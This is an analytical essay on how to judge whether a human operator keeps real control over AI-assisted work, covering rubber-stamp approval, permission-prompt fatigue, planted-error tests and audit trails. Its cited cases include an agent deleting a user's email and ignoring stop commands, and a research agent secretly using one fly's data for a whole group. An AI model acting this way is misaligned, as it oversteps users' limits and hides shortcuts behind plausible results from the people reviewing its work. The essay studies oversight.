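# Meaningful human control over AI-amplified work: how to judge whether an operator has it

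## Formal authority and real control when AI does most of the work

Meaningful human control requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be attributable to a person who understands it. Having a person present is not enough. Campaigners first used the phrase about autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to medicine, the courts and creative work, where a machine may now do most of a task while a person takes formal responsibility for the result.

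An operator is a person who directs or reviews an AI system's work and issues it under their own name. AI lets an operator issue much more work than before. Amplification is the ratio of the work an operator issues with AI to the work they would issue without it. For example, a lawyer who issued two contracts a week without AI and now issues thirty a week with it has an amplification of 15.

At that ratio, an operator can keep formal authority over the work while losing agency over it. Formal authority is the permission to act, approve or stop, the recorded role, and the legal liability that rules and settings give the operator. Agency is the operator's actual ability to shape the work according to their own judgement. When the lawyer typed every clause herself, her authority to send a contract was hard to tell apart from her ability to decide its contents. With thirty contracts a week, she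 keeps all the permissions and liability but may not know what clause 14 contains.

Agency also comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe it as a profile of several capacities, each more or less developed, including the capacity to represent a situation and the available options, to choose between those options, and to learn when outcomes differ from expectations. An operator can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, someone who is free to choose but never hears the results of their decisions has little chance to correct their own judgement. A yes or no is therefore usually too imprecise to describe whether an operator has control.

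### Where the phrase came from

Lena Trabucco's essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the control of weapons. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But its defence ministry's doctrine note described a drone that fires on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to a human, and concluded that this could be legal. Article 36 replied that a promise of "human control" meant very little unless somebody defined the term, because even a fully autonomous weapon has a human somewhere who set the parameters of its mission.

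The organisation therefore proposed three requirements. The operator must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Article 36 also insisted that control apply to individual attacks, and held that it stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out many attacks that each need timely consideration. Anyone who approves office work in batches faces a similar difficulty. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

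Agreement on the idea has been slow. Trabucco notes that US policy uses the phrase "appropriate human judgment" instead, and that nobody has settled how much control is enough. She also objects to counting accountability as a form of control, because it comes after the attack and meaningful control must affect what the system does. In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. They gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

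Meanwhile the idea spread to civilian work. In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two general conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that its results lead back to at least one responsible human. They also began to apply these conditions to self-driving cars. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) extends the demand to medical diagnosis and court rulings, on the principle that human choices must truly shape the outcome. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, applies it to art and writing, starting from the observation that generative AI can expand what a person produces without a matching increase in their creative agency.

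A standard for single lethal attacks will need changes to fit a claims office or a software team, because most office decisions are smaller and many are reversible. The worry about the person who presses the button still applies, and there is evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

### How an operator can be liable and have little effect

A well-documented case from health insurance involved simple matching software, well short of today's AI. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used software on certain claims to compare each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for that diagnosis. Mismatches went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2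 seconds each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patient records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

In many US states, insurance rules require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. On paper, Cigna had a qualified doctor who had the power to decide and whose signature was on the letter. But if the documents are accurate, the outcome depended almost entirely on the list.

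Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this arrangement quasi-automation, in which a human acts as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic decision process. One of his examples is a police officer at a border who receives software-generated flags on passengers, based on airline booking records and social media. The officer can in theory ignore a flag, but Wagner argues that officers in practice follow nearly every one, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate the software. The officer is personally liable for mistakes, while no framework holds the developers liable for theirs. This example has the same structure as the Cigna case, but the evidence is weaker than the Cigna spreadsheets because Wagner's account of what officers do rests partly on conversations with people who know the practice.

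Two terms help to describe it. Role responsibility covers the duties a person is assigned and must account for. Causal responsibility is the person's actual contribution to what the human and the system produce together. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give three reasons why the two come apart:

- The operator may lack the authority that the duties require, like a reviewer who must guarantee the quality of a product but cannot stop its release.
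- The operator may have the authority and be unable to use it, because the system is too opaque for them to follow.
- The operator may be free to override anything and still make little difference, because factors in the automation or the environment leave their actions only a minor effect on the likely outcomes.

More permissions would help only the operator who lacks authority. Douer and Meyer point out that in all these situations the law may hold a person fully responsible for harm that they could not prevent or barely helped to cause. Other writers call this position a moral crumple zone. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal authority from effective influence. It treats a human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to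 someone else.

Amplification makes each of those conditions harder to meet, because they all take time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a package of code changes that a developer submits for approval. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

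A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to add. But that seems unlikely to explain why silent approvals would double just as reviewers' workload doubled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a related pattern in public AI research code on GitHub. For the contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the share of changes that another human formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The evidence is mixed, though. Changes written with AI typically got less review than other changes, but that gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very prolific people may account for much of it.

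An operator can delegate most of the work to AI and still keep control. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who handed over the coding and much of the technical review to AI agents, but personally decided what went into the product that customers use and what the agents would carry forward as lasting project knowledge. The agents had no access to production data. The operator did not inspect the code line by line, but kept control at the points where the agents' work would have lasting consequences. When a reviewing agent was added, the operator also had to judge how far to trust it. This is only one case, but it is enough to show that the share of the work a person reads is not, on its own, a measure of control.

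### The claims assessor: an invented example

In this invented example, an insurance assessor used to settle 10 claims a day, spending 45 minutes on each. With an AI system, she now signs 200 a day, an amplification of 20. Her working day is still 450 minutes, so each claim gets 2.25 minutes. Every file reaches her with a recommendation to accept or refuse the claim and written reasons for it. She may change any recommendation, and each decision goes out in her name.

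She signs 1,000 files in a five-day week. Suppose 50 of the system's recommendations are wrong. Nobody in a real office would know that number in advance, but we need a count to apply the tests.

| The system recommends | Files | Recommendations she changes | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 800 | 24 | 40 |
| Refuse | 200 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 50 |

Her override rate, the share of the system's proposals that she changes, is 3%, and the system's error rate is 5%. These rates don't show whether her changes reduced the number of errors or increased it. If all 30 of her changes corrected errors, 20 errors remain. If she changed only correct recommendations, all 50 errors remain and she has added 30, for a total of 80.

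She also has limited time. The week contains 2,250 minutes, enough to examine 50 files in the old way if she signs the other 950 without looking at them. She might do better by spending seconds on routine files and half an hour on doubtful ones, but then she needs a way to tell which files are doubtful. If she relies on the system's own statement of reasons for this, her check is not independent of the system.

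### Good results and the feeling of being in charge

The quality of the assessor's decisions doesn't show how much control she has. If she signed all 1,000 files unread, she would still issue 950 correct decisions, because 95% of the AI's recommendations are correct, but she would have no control over any individual recommendation. An assessor who studied every file and overruled sound recommendations would have a lot of control but make more mistakes.

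Data from the software company show the same separation. He and colleagues found that while human review decreased, the share of submitted changes that the company accepted stayed flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A manager who looked only at these results would have had no reason to suspect that review had changed.

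Control matters even if results stay good, for two reasons. First, the system's 95% success rate applies only to present conditions. When the insurer rewrites its policies or an unfamiliar kind of claim arrives, somebody has to be able to notice if the recommendations go wrong. Second, the average doesn't help the claimants behind the 10 wrong refusals, who need a person able to reconsider their cases.

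The operator's own sense of control is no better a guide. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of how people felt about texts they wrote with AI, one participant felt "obviously still in control of the piece" after deleting a few sentences. The title alludes to a story about baking, in which customers did not need to add the egg, but adding it was enough to make the result feel homemade. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that people can feel great ownership of things they could not have made alone, such as an illustrated graphic novel. It leaves open whether this happens mainly to people who, like art critics, can judge such work well without being able to produce it. Their feeling might be partly justified, because someone who can tell good work from bad and send back what falls short does shape the result.

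The assessor changes six files a day. That may be enough to make her feel conscientious, and it may be real supervision. Someone who has to decide which it is must answer these questions:

1. Do her permissions and approvals work? She needs the evidence, the time and the practical freedom to refuse, and she needs to catch a fair number of the 50 wrong recommendations.
2. What do the records prove? A log with 1,000 signatures and 30 changes may contain no sign of whether she considered a file before signing it.
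3. What does her liability establish, and do the legal tests of human involvement require that she had any influence?
4. Does the work follow her reasons? If she came to think that a flood clause deserved a more generous reading, would next week's files come out differently?
5. How much do the outcomes depend on her, compared with a week in which she accepted every recommendation?
6. Who is the author of the statements of reasons that go out under her name, and could she defend one to the claimant who receives it?
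7. Given all these answers, over which parts of the work does she have control, and what would the insurer have to change to give her the rest?

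## Testing whether permissions and approvals work

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Some commands can delete files or publish private data, so these agents often ask for permission before they act. An operator may answer dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, which makes coding a good field for testing how well approvals work.

### What a click on "approve" proves

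Anthropic, an AI company, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. The operator describes a task in ordinary language and the agent chooses the steps. It can read and search files without asking. In its manual mode, it pauses before running a command or changing a file and shows the proposed action for the operator to approve or deny. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes a "don't ask again" answer, which turns one approval into a standing rule. Anthropic explains elsewhere in its documentation that the agent offers this answer only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

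Anyone measuring how carefully an operator reads these prompts should first check that a refusal stops the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. The requirement to confirm existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and no software enforced it. The easiest test is to refuse a harmless action and see whether it happens anyway.

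If refusals do work, a click on "approve" proves only that someone at the keyboard let an action go ahead while a certain text was on the screen. They may not have read the text, and reading it may not have helped them much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the operator the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script. Approving it runs whatever code the script contains, none of which the operator sees.

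Approval is also a poor guide to what the operator wanted. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. They conclude that permission systems should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read them carefully.

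### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the individual prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

The percentages alone don't show whether users read plans more closely or plans give them more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, but rarely has reason to reject a command to run the tests.

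Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run whatever the tester clicked.

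Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether an action may proceed, and this blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
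|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester working behind the automated check would have added 6 blocked commands to its 937.

The 13.6% may not apply to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have assumed that the test environment was safe to damage. Someone whose own customer database is at stake might look harder. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in a post announcing that the automated check would become the default.

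Yan's study, which had no company backing, found a much better result for human approval. It put 113 American adults from outside the software industry in charge of a simulated assistant handling a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and the study took about 11 minutes. The high proportion of excessive actions probably kept people alert.

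Some of the apparent failures may not have been failures. When the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 participants approved. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. Only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. So approval can stop a good share of unwanted actions when the prompts are readable and the session is short. The testers in Anthropic's experiment faced a longer run of prompts and probably had little reason to care.

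### Habit, deference and lack of time

The drop over a session in Anthropic's data looks like habit, with people no longer examining each prompt after seeing many harmless ones. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the testers who were shown the dangerous command early also approved it.

Habit also seems to build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second. Written comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. The changes under review had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

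Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as how closely the reviewer looks, so better code would also produce fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

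A second cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes a broader condition called cognitive surrender, in which a person never forms an answer of their own and adopts the AI's with little or no scrutiny. By contrast, someone who uses a calculator for one step of their own reasoning is only offloading that step.

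Their three experiments at the Wharton business school used seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by almost 12 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

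The 80% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have given the same wrong answers unaided, and those who asked for help may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because the experimenters assigned the conditions at random and counted everyone, including participants who ignored the chatbot.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). In the third experiment, participants who received immediate feedback and a small payment for each correct answer rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so either might account for most of the improvement. Even with both, people followed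 more than half of the wrong answers.

At work, lack of time also determines how many items anyone examines at all. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers had about twice as many changes to read, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and automated reviewers looked at about 84% of them, up from 19%.

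The volume of work seems a likelier cause of the decline in human review there than excessive trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were just as likely to get a human review as the others, and they drew about 9% more human comments. These results come from one company that pushed AI unusually hard, and the decline is not universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined AI research code from 224 organisations and found that people kept reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI.

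The claims assessor has 2.25 minutes for each file, and nearly all the recommendations she reviews are sound, so she has reason to worry about all three causes. To find out whether she still catches errors, someone has to plant some in the recommendations.

### The planted-error test

A planted-error test puts known errors among the system's proposals, without real consequences, and counts how many the operator catches. Anthropic's experiment had this form. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, asks public agencies for something similar, namely to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. His own research found that reliance built up over time made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. An employer could run the test as follows:

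1. Choose errors that the system has made before or could plausibly make, in proportion to how often they occur and including the most harmful kinds. Two experienced people should agree, independently, that each recommendation is wrong. Then give the same files to a reviewer with plenty of time. If that person can't find an error either, it shows a gap in the evidence and says little about the operator's attention.
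2. Spread the errors at random through ordinary work, with equal numbers early and late in the session. Keep them rare, because an operator who meets one every few minutes will start hunting for them. The operator should know that such tests take place but not when.
3. Decide the number in advance. Twenty are enough to expose a very weak check, but a precise rate takes a hundred or more.
4. Keep real people out of it. Use copies of closed cases with the names changed, and have the software block any letter or payment from a planted file, whatever the operator decides. Don't put a false recommendation on a live case and trust someone to correct it later.
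5. Count false alarms as well. An operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the result means little without the share of sound proposals that they also reject.

In the invented claims office, the insurer adds 20 planted files to the assessor's 1,000 real ones. Two arrive in the first hour of each day and two in the last. By Friday she has corrected 3 and signed 17, a catch rate of 15%.

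With so few files, luck could account for much of that figure. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Its ends have a simple meaning: if her true catch rate were 3%, she would catch three or more of the 20 only about one time in forty, and if it were 38%, she would catch three or fewer about equally rarely. More files narrow the range:

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
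|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 60 | 9 | 15% | 7% to 27% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 24% |

The test is small, but even at the top of the interval she misses more than 60% of errors like these, so the insurer can't rely on her signature to stop them. She does seem to be detecting some of them. If she changed files at random at her 3% override rate, she would catch three or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time.

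If the planted errors resemble the real ones, she catches 7 or 8 of the week's 50 wrong recommendations, though the interval runs from 2 to 19. Whether her review improves the results overall also depends on how many correct recommendations she changes.

Twenty files are too few to show whether she tires. If she caught two of the ten early errors and one of the ten late ones, the difference could easily be chance. The insurer would need more than 100 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's data, from 17% to 5%. It could collect them over several months or pool the results of many assessors, but a pooled result describes the office as a whole and may not apply to her.

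### When most proposals are sound

A good system can produce a high approval rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether an assessor is catching errors. An assessor who caught all 50 errors and approved everything else would have a 95% approval rate. The real assessor's rate is 97%, and nobody could tell the two apart from that figure. If 97% of the commands Claude Code proposes should be approved, Anthropic's users are approving at the right rate, but they may still be approving the wrong ones.

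The planted-error test avoids this problem because its catch rate counts only proposals that should be rejected. The number of sound proposals doesn't affect the result.

The manager could also argue that if errors are rare and careful reading takes a long time, it may be sensible for the operator to read little, and a low catch rate then reflects a reasonable use of her time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. This is a fair defence of the operator, and I would not want an insurer to discipline anyone for a 15% catch rate when it allows 2.25 minutes per file. But an operator who has good reason not to read the files is still not checking them, and an employer that lists her approval as a safeguard is describing a check that rarely happens.

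How much that matters depends on the harm. If a missed error costs a few pounds and the customer can get the money back, light review may be enough. Errors that could lead to wrongly refusing a claim for urgent treatment call for closer review, even if they happen only once in a thousand files.

### Replacing the operator's approval with an automated check

Anthropic responded to its findings by removing most of the prompts. In auto mode, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, an AI classifier checks each risky action against a list of rules and the user's request. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a wrong decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. The operator is notified after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In August Anthropic made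 auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps.

By Anthropic's figures, this is safer than relying on a typical user's approvals, though it may be less safe than relying on a careful user's. In an earlier test on 52 actions that had gone beyond what real users wanted, the classifier missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as consent for a much more drastic action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

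But the automated check can improve safety without increasing the operator's agency. Suppose the insurer installed a check that caught 89% of the assessor's 50 wrong recommendations each week, leaving five or six errors, compared with 42 or 43 under her review alone. Claimants would be much better off, but the assessor would understand no more of the files than before and would have no more say in how the office decides them. If the insurer then stopped showing her the files, the results would hardly change.

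Such a check could increase her agency in two ways. It could enforce limits she had set in advance, and Claude Code lets users add their own rules. It could also free her time for decisions where her judgement matters. Coding operators, for example, might spend less time on permission prompts and more on the plans they often reject. It isn't clear that they do. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, so at least some of the time may be going into more output, which somebody then has to review.

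An operator may not notice that one permission design blocks less than another. Yan compared three designs, in which participants approved every action, left some actions to a model, or wrote standing rules. Those who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than those who approved each action, but all three groups reported a high degree of control.

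## Reading an audit trail for evidence of control

An employer who can't rely on an operator's own sense of control may instead look at the audit trail, which records who did what and when. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident ledger of events and decisions, with enough context to interpret them. Tamper-evident means that a later alteration leaves a visible sign.

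### What the usual fields prove

The core fields of an audit trail are identity, time, action and approval. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool that looks for gaps in a company's compliance with the EU's AI Act. The tool checks that logs record the AI system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags, and that the company keeps the logs for at least six months.

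Such a log can show who signed a decision, which may help settle who is liable for a mistake. It does not show what the operator saw, what she understood or what she could have changed. If it stores only the final version, it also does not show what she changed.

Making an audit trail more secure doesn't show whether the operator had control. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record for every piece of software that AI agents help to write. They work for JFrog, a software company, and report no results from using the design. They acknowledge that a valid signature shows who produced the record and that nobody has edited it since, but not that it is complete or true. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner, but naming human reviewers is optional. In their sample record, the owner and the reviewer are the same person.

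It is especially hard to tell from a log whether the operator could have intervened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that a list of actions and times doesn't show whether a person had the authority to stop an action and enough time to use it. Even a tamper-proof log may lack this information. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels try to answer such questions from different kinds of log, but has published no results, so this remains an argument about what the records contain. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

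### A finished task that hid a shortcut

Passi and Singh observed a team in a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. The team's biologists and computer scientists test how well AI agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary research tasks. They run each task under fixed conditions and then study the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously. The meeting notes Passi and Singh cite date from October to December 2025.

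In one task, an agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers in the accepted range. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used data from a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the study, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

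Ryo also described an error that is harder to spot. In one task, the agent labels each video frame by whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. The agent may move data between two programming languages, Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If it doesn't adjust for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. Ryo quickly checks this kind of analysis by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks, but they may still alternate after a one-frame shift.

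Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what it does. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. In the fly task, the goal was appropriate and the output acceptable, but the agent skipped a necessary step. An insurance system could likewise reach the right decision on a claim by applying the wrong clause. An auditor who checked only the decision would miss the error, and the same error might produce a wrong decision on the next claim.

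According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge means that the operator understands what the system can do, how it fails and how to direct it.
- Observation means that the operator can see and interpret the steps and assumptions behind an output, as well as the output itself.
- Control means that the operator can direct the system, for example by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions.
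- Intervention means that the operator can step in early enough to pause, correct or undo the work.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed emphasised intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. Ordinary logs also emphasise intervention, recording signatures and changes but little about what the operator observed or knew.

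Passi and Singh consider auditing after the event necessary, because the team would have accepted the fly result if it had looked only at the output. But an audit finds failures only after they have happened, and it can require a lot of reading. In one test they cite, five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. Even after reading the log, a user often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. Passi and Singh advise against asking the agent to explain itself, because its account may be incomplete or wrong.

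Anyone can check a geography answer on a map without opening the log. The log matters more when the method matters, as in science or in a refusal letter that has to state its grounds. Auditing was also easier in the laboratory, where staff were looking for failures and had time to investigate them. A claims office with the same problem would probably find fewer. The study doesn't count how often agents took shortcuts, so it doesn't show how common shortcuts are.

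### Connecting a log to authority and remedy

An auditor may understand a log perfectly and still be unable to help the person the decision affected. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority behind it and to a procedure for questioning and changing the outcome. In one of their examples, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. The company may have a complete log, but the passenger has no notice, no reference number and no way to get the cancellation corrected.

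One way to read an audit trail is to follow one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. For a refused insurance claim, a reviewer would find out who authorised the system to assess the claim, what the system did, and what evidence connects the request to the refusal. The reviewer would also find out where a person could have stopped the refusal, who checked it independently, how the insurer could reverse it, and how the claimant can challenge it.

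Shi and DiFranzo then looked for these stages in 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. They found a clear account of monitoring or traces in 37. Only 6 clearly showed a checkpoint before a consequential action, 4 showed independent validation, 2 showed a means of recovery and 1 showed a way to challenge the result.

Those counts are low partly because the standard was strict. Another 40 documents partly described checkpoints, and 38 partly described recovery. One person did most of the coding, and a research paper about an agent's abilities seldom needs to describe a complaints procedure. Companies may also have unpublished controls. The counts are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of how well companies handle complaints.

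Different people need different parts of the same record. The assessor needs the evidence before she signs. An auditor needs to know which versions of the policy and the system were in force that day. The claimant needs a reference number, the ground for the refusal and the name of someone who can reverse it. Zhu and Cai add that affected people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy, because they may neither operate the system nor have asked it to act.

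### Two log entries for the same claim

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer claims £2,400 after a pipe bursts. The system recommends refusal because it attributes the damage to a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The assessor changes the recommendation and pays the claim. An ordinary log might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 0417, water damage, £2,400 |
| System | Version 3.2, recommends refusal |
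| Assessor | Staff number 12 |
| Decision | Changed to accept |
| Signed | Tuesday, 14:10:30 |

A logged override shows that someone using the operator's account overruled the system, but not whether the operator studied the evidence or simply accepts every insurance claim that mentions a burst pipe.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the record of a human decision also include the person's authority, the information the system presented and any modifications. The entry below goes further, to give an auditor something to test:

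| Added field | Entry for claim 0417 | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material opened | Photographs and plumber's report | The evidence was on her screen | That she read or understood it |
| Time spent | 3 minutes 10 seconds | The most time she can have spent on the open file | That she was paying attention |
| View before seeing the recommendation | 14:08:50, "Pay" | She took a position before this recommendation could influence her | That her position was well founded |
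| Alternatives shown | Refuse, pay in full, pay in part, send an inspector | The software offered these choices | That her targets left her free to use them |
| Change made | Refusal became payment, and she rewrote the statement of reasons | Her action altered this decision | That the new decision was better |
| Reason given before approval | 14:10:20, "Plumber dates the burst to 3 March. The corrosion is on another joint." | She stated a ground before signing | That this was her real ground |

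Several of these fields are better at ruling out control than at establishing it. If she had a file open for only four seconds, she didn't read the two-page report in it, but three minutes wouldn't prove that she did. The individual times for the week are still useful, because an average of 2.25 minutes per file can hide very different ways of working. She might spend one minute on each of 900 files and 13.5 minutes on each of the other 100. The log would show which 100 she chose, and an auditor could check whether they were the doubtful ones.

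The written reason is the best evidence of understanding in this entry because it includes a fact from the plumber's report that contradicts the system's explanation. "Agree with recommendation" would be much weaker evidence, as would a good reason that only rephrased the system's explanation.

If reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, the audit trail can also show disagreements that an ordinary log misses. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that makes reviewers complete their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's, then displays the two side by side. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers record a judgement first and how often it differs from the AI's.

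Suppose the assessor records her first view of 100 claims. It differs from the system's recommendation on 12, but she signs the system's version of 9 of those. An ordinary log would show the 3 changes, in line with her usual 3% override rate, but not the 9 times she gave way. She may have had good reasons to change her mind, or she may have deferred to the system out of habit. Somebody would have to reopen those 9 files to find out.

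### Unread logs, late reasons and surveillance

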